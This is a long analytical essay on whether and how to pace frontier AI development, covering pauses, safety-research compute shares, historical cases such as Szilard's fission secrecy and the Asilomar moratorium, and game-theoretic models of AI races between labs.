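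Regulators could avoid the rush by also limiting the pace after a pause. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the company could repeat its original progress with an eighth of its computers instead of half. The rest could do safety research or serve customers. In the most cautious version, the company spends a year on nothing but safety and then gives safety all the computers it can spare. This leaves a 2% risk if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but customers get nothing for 30 months. A less cautious version, with 7.5 months of safety research first and some service to customers afterwards, leaves an 8% risk. Customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of the value over the first two.

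### More safety research without delay

A company can also move computers from serving customers to safety research, without reducing capability research. This doesn't delay new systems, and the company keeps its lead. Gan examines rules that reduce the value customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5%. If the company uses the freed computers to raise safety research steadily from 5% to 14.8% of its total, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

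Spending the same allowance early lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. Safety research starts with more than a third of the computers, and its share falls back to 5% by the midpoint of the capability scale. Knowledge gained early gives some protection against nearly all of the later danger. Customers also give up less at the start, when the company has fewer computers and its models are worse. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by about half.

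This may be the easiest of Gan's policies for a company in a race to accept, but it still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. Pausing capability research for a year at the start and moving its computers to safety research would lower that to 15%.

Whether customers should bear the loss from reducing risk depends partly on how a company uses its computers. If capability research uses more than 64% of the total, customers lose less for the same reduction in risk when the company takes computers from that research. According to Anthropic's accounts, as Gan reports them, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of this paid for free users and safety work, so capability research's share could be above or below 64%.

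A company might also label capability work as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making the company publish what it does with the computers reserved for safety, so that its competitors would share any gain in capability. This would remove much of the reason to cheat. But many projects advance both safety and capability, and publishing that work would help other groups catch up.

### When standing still is unsafe

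The case for delay looks weaker if the world is already dangerous without more advanced AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, faster development can lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer, so that they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

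Suppose existing weapons carry a 1% yearly risk of ending civilisation until somebody develops a reliable defence. If the defence takes 50 years, the chance of disaster before then is about 39%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defence takes 25 years and the chance is about 22%. If all technology stopped advancing, the defence would never be developed, and disaster would eventually become almost certain.

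In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the conclusion to development that speeds up equally in every sector. The conclusion is therefore a good reply to Yudkowsky's wish for slower economic growth, but a poor objection to slowing AI while safety research continues. Even equal growth across sectors could make AI more dangerous if, as Yudkowsky argued, it helps the builders of unsafe AI more than it helps safety researchers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster development can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or the development adds enough danger, and Yudkowsky's circle expected both with AI.

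On Gan's assumptions, pausing AI alone would be a mistake only if other dangers were very large or the risk from AI were very small. Suppose other technologies carry a 1% yearly risk that safe AI would remove. A year's pause then adds about 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, but cuts the hazard from AI by 63%. If the risk from AI is 75%, that is a reduction of about 0.87. At 5%, the reduction is about 0.03, which is still more than the 0.01 added. At 1%, it is only 0.006, so the pause does more harm than good.

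## What past technologies and actual pauses show about timing

Gan had to assume how much researchers learn during a pause. Other writers instead use a small number of real cases, which most of them chose already knowing how they ended. These cases are still useful for learning which practical details made a delay work or fail.

### What the United States did with a four-year lead

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. The average gap between new nuclear powers was almost five years from the first American test to China's in October 1964. By comparison, recent estimates mostly put open-weight AI models four to eight months behind the leading models.

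The intervals were this long even though much of the knowledge had leaked. Shulman (2011) points out that Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and that Britain had officially taken part. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one, but Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium, build a reactor and make enough plutonium, and their production reactor did not start until June 1948. A stolen AI model, unlike a stolen bomb design, is already the finished product. The nuclear intervals therefore offer some guidance on how long a follower might need to train its own leading model, which takes scarce chips and large data centres, but almost none on how long it takes to obtain a model that somebody else has trained.

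In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the dates of several technology races between states. The table shows which states came first and second in five of them, with months added where they matter.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
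| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The first American in space did not reach orbit, and the first who did flew ten months after Yuri Gagarin. The Soviet device of 1953 was much weaker than the American one, and a full equivalent came only in 1955. People who measure the lag between AI models face the same problem. The list contains only races that both superpowers badly wanted to win, so it probably makes gaps look shorter than they are for technology in general. That bias may matter little for AI, because both the United States and China badly want to lead in it.

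A leader might not use its time for safety. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and both countries kept building bombs. In December 1960 members of Congress and scientists touring NATO bases saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by a lone young American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that the bombs in Europe be fitted with electronic locks, a basic safety device that stops anyone without a code from arming a weapon. This was 17 years after the first nuclear test and 13 years after the American monopoly ended.

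The 17 years somewhat overstate the delay, because the United States placed few weapons with allies before the mid-1950s. Engineers had a working lock soon after somebody in authority wanted one, so engineering was not the main cause of the delay. But commanders worried that the lock might fail in a war.

The absence of unauthorized detonations in those years doesn't show that safety measures can safely arrive late, because luck played a part in the wider safety record. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. Had that switch failed, the record we now judge by would include an accidental nuclear explosion. Even then, people would have survived to improve the switches, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument no one survives the first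 serious failure to correct it.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tried to gain time by slowing the spread of nuclear knowledge before anybody had a bomb. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a plan he proposed in 1935, in which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. Szilard expected most people to find action "premature" until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

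In January 1939 Szilard learned that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause more than one further split. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it was real and taking precautions.

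Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, but said only that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear laboratory was probably working on fission, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. On the night of his discovery, Szilard had little doubt that the world "was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Fermi agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted to. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a better plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading physicists in Britain and the United States agreed,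 as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that it would work.

Joliot refused. His group believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for its discoveries to get money for nuclear power. Weart adds that the French could hardly believe everyone would keep to such a pact, especially when it seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, gives another reason: the *Physical Review* had published an American letter that was sent in before all the Americans had joined. One refusal was enough to end the plan, and most fission research stayed public for about another year.

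Katja Grace studied whether Szilard really foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Her conclusions, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), are mixed. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. Joliot's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

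Secrecy did work in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a cheap form of carbon. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, took Szilard's side. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure, got a discouraging result, and had no published figure to check it against. In the spring of 1940, American physicists also set up a voluntary committee to review papers that journal editors were unsure about publishing. According to the Smyth report, the arrangement was very successful.

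Secrecy could still be useful despite starting late, because the bomb depended on a series of discoveries. By the end of March 1939 anybody could read that fission releases neutrons. But Weart's list of unpublished discoveries includes the usefulness of carbon, the production of plutonium and the possibility of separating enough uranium for a bomb. AI developers can likewise withhold later methods after publishing earlier ones. But they are in a weaker position than the physicists because they sell access to the result. DeepSeek matched o1 within four months despite OpenAI's secrecy. AI companies can also announce results on their own websites, so a committee of journal editors would have little control over them.

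### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974 biologists achieved the voluntary restraint that the physicists had failed to achieve in 1939. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that they can put it into bacteria, which then copy it. By 1973 the method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. As far as anybody knows, scientists complied.

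The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. A few experiments remained off limits. The others required physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and often biological ones: bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama spent about a year creating such a strain. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

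Several conditions made it possible for a small field to pause. The leading researchers knew one another, and the people asking for the pause were giving up their own experiments. Most of the researchers depended on a few public funders, who could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored the request. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments, so laboratories could continue other work. Hardly anyone was selling a product yet. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such a meeting had become harder to repeat because so many scientists now worked for companies with commercial interests.

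The biologists also knew what they had to do, which was to rank experiments by danger and weaken a bacterium. Good researchers could do both in months or a year, so a short pause was long enough to agree on a plan. Developers who pause AI have no comparable list of tasks. They can use the time to improve security, which they understand fairly well, but nobody knows how long it would take to find a reliable way to align a superintelligent system.

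It is unclear whether the moratorium prevented any harm. The feared epidemics never came, and US officials began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s as experience suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than biologists had thought. Much of this reassurance came from experiments done under containment after the pause, which supports Amodei's view that people learn about safety by studying working systems. The case shows that competing scientists can stop when they lose little by it, but it provides no evidence about what they would do if each month of delay lost them a large part of their lead.

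### The 2023 letter and OpenAI's four-year promise

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that the laboratories use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

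No leading developer agreed to pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. A real pause might therefore have delayed the leading company very little, at least in those six months.

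Unlike the biologists of 1974, most of the signers had no training runs to stop. The companies also had no common funder, and nobody had a test for whether an unfinished system would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter did help make the risk a political issue. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up the institutes now called UK AISI and CAISI, which test models. It is hard to say how much of this came from the letter, since ChatGPT had already caught governments' attention.

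In July 2023, OpenAI tried a different approach, one that required no agreement with rivals. It formed a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

In its best-known experiment, the team studied how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. Researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, often wrongly, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model and came close to the level of GPT-3.5, but fell short of its full ability. The team published the results in December 2023, five months after it started work.

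In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people who knew the team's work, reported that month that the team had never received the fifth of computing power it was promised. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so some of the work continued. Much of the evidence comes from people who left unhappy, but the disbanding is not in dispute.

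Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the amount it pledged would have become a smaller share of its computing power each year, because the pledge was for a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in his scenario, that amount would be 5% of the total after a year and less than 0.1% after four. Bengio and his colleagues later proposed a fixed share of research budgets, which would have avoided this problem.

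### Why six weeks became three days

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lifland reports that when the AI Futures Project added the delay to its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later in the median result, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

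The difference is so large because Anthropic postponed one pretraining run but did not stop its research. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Until the run starts, researchers can keep testing better methods on a smaller scale, with help from the company's existing models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. The postponed run can use everything researchers discovered during the delay, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been.

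A company can also improve the models it already has through reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on this stage. The stage can matter a great deal. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress.

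Stopping capability research completely for 42 days would set it back 42 days, while continuing at 94% of normal speed over the same period would set it back about two and a half. The 94% is only an illustration, but a result of two to three days implies that, in the group's model, the missing run slows Anthropic's research very little.

The second step was a rule that Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimates that such a wait, applied until AI can do nearly all white-collar work, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the group's model in which a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The shorter delay has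 the larger effect because it applies to every new model, but the total is still only about a month because the previous model is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offered slowdown tiny. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during the waits.

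These estimates measure how much later a capability arrives, but delaying it is only part of a pause's purpose. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety-related work. McAleese had counted only 40 safety researchers at the company in 2025. A hundred people do more than eleven person-years of work in six weeks, and if the move lasts, it could matter much more than the delay. Better security could also prevent a theft that would erase the company's lead overnight. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how much safer the next model will be as a result.

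Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is reasonable if the next product also comes out six weeks late. But if the modelled figure is right, the delay sets Anthropic's research back only a few days, so it does the company little harm and gains the world little time. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, gave up the experiments themselves.

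Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a false pause. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading developers. He added that companies had to use the extra time to install serious controls.

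## Whether more competitors mean less safety

A company that delays a model for safety reasons has to guess whether a competitor will use the delay to take the lead. This seems more likely when there are more competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a short mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but there is an exception. Economists who studied the question in 2025 and 2026 have reached conflicting answers.

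### A race in which safety costs speed

Suppose *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works well with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

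A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where the teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, ability mostly decides the race, but if it is small, a reckless team can beat much more capable ones.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, as each reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. The result depends on what the teams know.

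Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. The team values its own win at *s* and a rival's at *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which gives an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Only the loss depends on the number of teams. A team in a large field will probably lose, so its own recklessness will probably never matter, and it has less reason to be careful.

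If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', more capable teams choose more safety, and the same kind of calculation gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). The most capable team always wins, but it may still take large risks if its capability is modest, because it cannot tell that its rivals are even weaker.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. A careful leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead allows, as in the strategy of using a lead for safety. With *n* teams the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as more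 teams join.

Safety can never exceed 1, so each formula for risk changes once *μ* is large enough for some winners to be completely safe.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Risk of disaster when *μ* is small | Risk of disaster when *μ* is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | 0, once *μ* reaches *en* |
| Its own | *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), once *μ* reaches *k* |
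| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), once *μ* reaches *e* |

In an example with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, two teams that know no one's capability, including their own, each choose a safety of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of half that number. The more capable team has an average capability of 1, so average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If capabilities are public, the average lead is 0.5, which would again give a 50% risk, but leads above 1 add no safety, so the risk is 52%. With five teams, the risks in these three cases are 70%, 75% and 75%.

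This race becomes more dangerous as the teams in it know more. Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI teams of 2013 were close to the safest case because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now know much more because public tests show roughly who is ahead, though each company still keeps its newest models private.

But public information is sometimes safer than private information. With enmity of 0.5 and the same *μ*, two teams run a 30% risk if capabilities are public and 33% if each knows only its own. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds more generally that public capabilities are less risky than private ones unless small differences in performance largely decide the race. Rivals who know each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close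 and cut safety drastically.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Five ignorant teams with *e* = 0.5 run a 40% risk instead of 70%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing projects and merging teams, and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

### When a third competitor helps

Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-capability teams take risks in this case, and that the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the best of two.

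This is only part of the explanation, because extra teams also raise the capability a team needs before it chooses full safety. With two teams, that threshold is 1.5. There is a 14% chance that both teams fall short of it, and the winner then runs an average risk of one in three. With five teams, the threshold is 3. All five fall short of it 24% of the time, so the winner is more likely to have chosen less than full safety. But the best of the five is then usually only slightly below the threshold, and its average risk is one in six.

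The benefit of adding teams soon disappears. The risk is lowest, at about 3%, with three or four teams, then rises to 6% with six, 12.5% with seven and 34% with ten. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, adding teams has no benefit, and going from two to five raises the risk from 12% to 27%. The exception is a reason to doubt that every merger makes AI safer, but it is a poor argument for having dozens of developers.

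### What the race leaves out

Some of the model's assumptions make the race look too safe. It assumes that any team can choose complete safety if it accepts a lower score, whereas Yudkowsky's circle thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, whatever they sacrifice. It also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, so a careless team that finishes a month later does no harm. Emery-Xu relaxes this second assumption and finds that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. The model also leaves out time, so a larger field cannot make the decisive machine arrive sooner, which was Yudkowsky's main worry about the spread of AI.

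Other assumptions probably make the race look more dangerous than it is. Teams in the model choose only once, and they cannot reward a cautious rival, sign an agreement or lose customers after an accident. The model also assumes that every improvement in safety slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product more useful, as training on human feedback did for ChatGPT. All the teams have equal enmity and draw their abilities from the same range. Armstrong and colleagues suggested varying the enmity, making the teams' information less exact and letting the race unfold over time, and later models do some of this.

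### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its own resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

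When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an example with invented numbers, two equally matched firms each stand to gain 10 from winning safely and to lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance whichever firm wins. For the winner, AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A firm that stays in the race wins half the time, so its expected value is −16. If one firm drops out, the other builds AGI anyway, and the expected value for the firm that left is −20. Both would be better off if neither built AGI, but neither gains by dropping out alone. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

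Executives who warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building it may be sincere. They may dislike the race and want common rules that would free them from it. They may also be attempting regulatory capture, since a company can want both a slower race and fewer competitors.

The effect of resources also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend part of the increase on safety, but more dangerous if there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public project that joins the race are more promising in some circumstances.

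Gan studies how fast labs move, holding the share of computing power they devote to safety at 5%. In the 18-month scenario from Gan's work on pauses, three labs each choose how much computing power to give to capability research. A lab will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard enough. If delayed income were the only consideration, the required reduction would be 0.25 percentage points. A lab that speeds up also endangers the other two but counts only its own loss, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. The chance to win the market from rivals adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

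Under a common rule that maximises the three labs' joint profits, the requirement is only 0.25, because some lab will win the prize whatever the pace. The labs then take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. But the rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. If the labs accept at most a year's delay, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

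| Labs in the race | Months to the final system | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 14.6 | 81% |

In this table, Gan holds the total danger at any given pace constant, so the risk rises only because the labs choose to go faster. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs.

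The 18 months is an assumption. Gan set the advantage of arriving early at the level that would make three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, a number that no market data support. The model therefore shows how much slower the labs might go if the advantage vanished, not how fast competition makes them go. The result is also smaller if AI is less dangerous. When the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

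If only one of the three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize for winning is compared with the business each lab keeps if it loses. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

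In Gan's model, open sharing removes the race if every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so none can win customers from the others by moving faster. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward, so each lab has to weigh the full danger against its own benefit. The labs slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone forcing them.

In the earlier example of a race between safety and capability groups, sharing had the opposite effect because every group kept working at the same rate. In Gan's account, labs respond to sharing by doing much less research. Bostrom also expected openness to reduce caution, but in his account groups with the same algorithms can still finish at different times, so each has a reason to hurry. Real releases resemble Bostrom's account more than Gan's ideal because labs publish late and keep some research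 private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

### Danger as a reason to hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and while the more advanced firm is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

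Suppose each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by about 10%, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by about 6%. If both firms advance by one unit a year, their profits grow by about 4% a year. If both keep level with a safety threshold that rises by half a unit a year, their profits grow by about 2% a year. Racing therefore adds about 2 percentage points to their annual growth, and both firms do better by keeping to the threshold if the annual risk of disaster from racing exceeds 2%.

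Competing firms may not hold themselves to the pace of safety, because each could still profit from getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, steady racing is no longer stable, because a firm that is ahead does better by pausing even if its rival keeps going. The firm behind catches up, and the two then move together at the pace of safety, without government intervention.

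*Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier draft of Emery-Xu's paper, mentions a possible historical parallel. Armies have seldom used biological weapons, although the treaty against them is weak, and some scholars think this is because the weapons are quite likely to infect the people who use them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which greater danger makes firms deploy as quickly as possible under a wider range of conditions, even when they expect to end up worse off. The winner takes nearly everything, and coming second is about as bad as a catastrophe, so the added danger does not deter firms from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the second firm continues to make money, so it has something to protect. Well-designed legal liability can slow firms even in the *Strategic Preemption* model, presumably because it makes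 recklessness costly for the firm responsible.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can work on a system for some time before its rival sees it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an informal agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, more information generally made outcomes worse, because teams could use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to respond to one another.

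*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart development once they stop. Danger comes only from further development, so stopping ends it. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at a predictable point, though usually later than a monopolist would choose. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. A firm that thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop has little reason to stop first, and if the firms trust each other too little, the race always ends in disaster. Moderately better monitoring can even do harm, because each firm may then wait for proof that the other has stopped, but very fast monitoring solves this problem.

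This restraint depends on firms knowing how dangerous their work is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the true hazard, but AI executives disagree about it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that when competitors push an unsafe activity towards an unknown limit, only the most reckless one determines which levels of activity are stable. This supports Yudkowsky's focus on the least careful group. But the paper also finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more reduces recklessness. Polborn is also one of the three economists who found that more firms make AGI riskier. Their joint model concerns how competitors divide limited resources between speed and safety, while Polborn's earlier model concerns how far they push a dangerous activity.

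Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately first. A large advantage for the first firm to release encourages both to release too early. But if the products are similar and private testing reveals little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and find out whether the technology is safe. Firms in the model can withdraw a product that turns out to be dangerous, so the result does not apply to a failure that nobody survives.

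The table sets out two assumptions that do much to separate these results.

| Model | What a competitor that falls behind can expect | Can competitors respond during the race? | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Part of the benefit of a safe AI, depending on enmity | No | Usually more danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No prize, but the same catastrophe | No | More danger |
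| Gan | The business it already has | No | More danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower profits | Yes, at any time | Not examined, as there are two firms |
| Choi and colleagues | A smaller share of the market | Yes, after the first release | Not examined, as there are two firms |

In all the models where more competitors mean more danger, competitors commit to their choices in advance, so nobody can reward restraint or respond to a breach. Restraint can last in models that allow quick responses, but most of those have only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping in time extends to larger groups, provided everyone sees every stop immediately and everyone is rational. The second condition is harder to meet in a larger group. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of being a fanatic, a firm with one rival can be 95% sure that it faces no fanatics, while a firm with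 nine rivals can be only 63% sure.

### People playing the race for money

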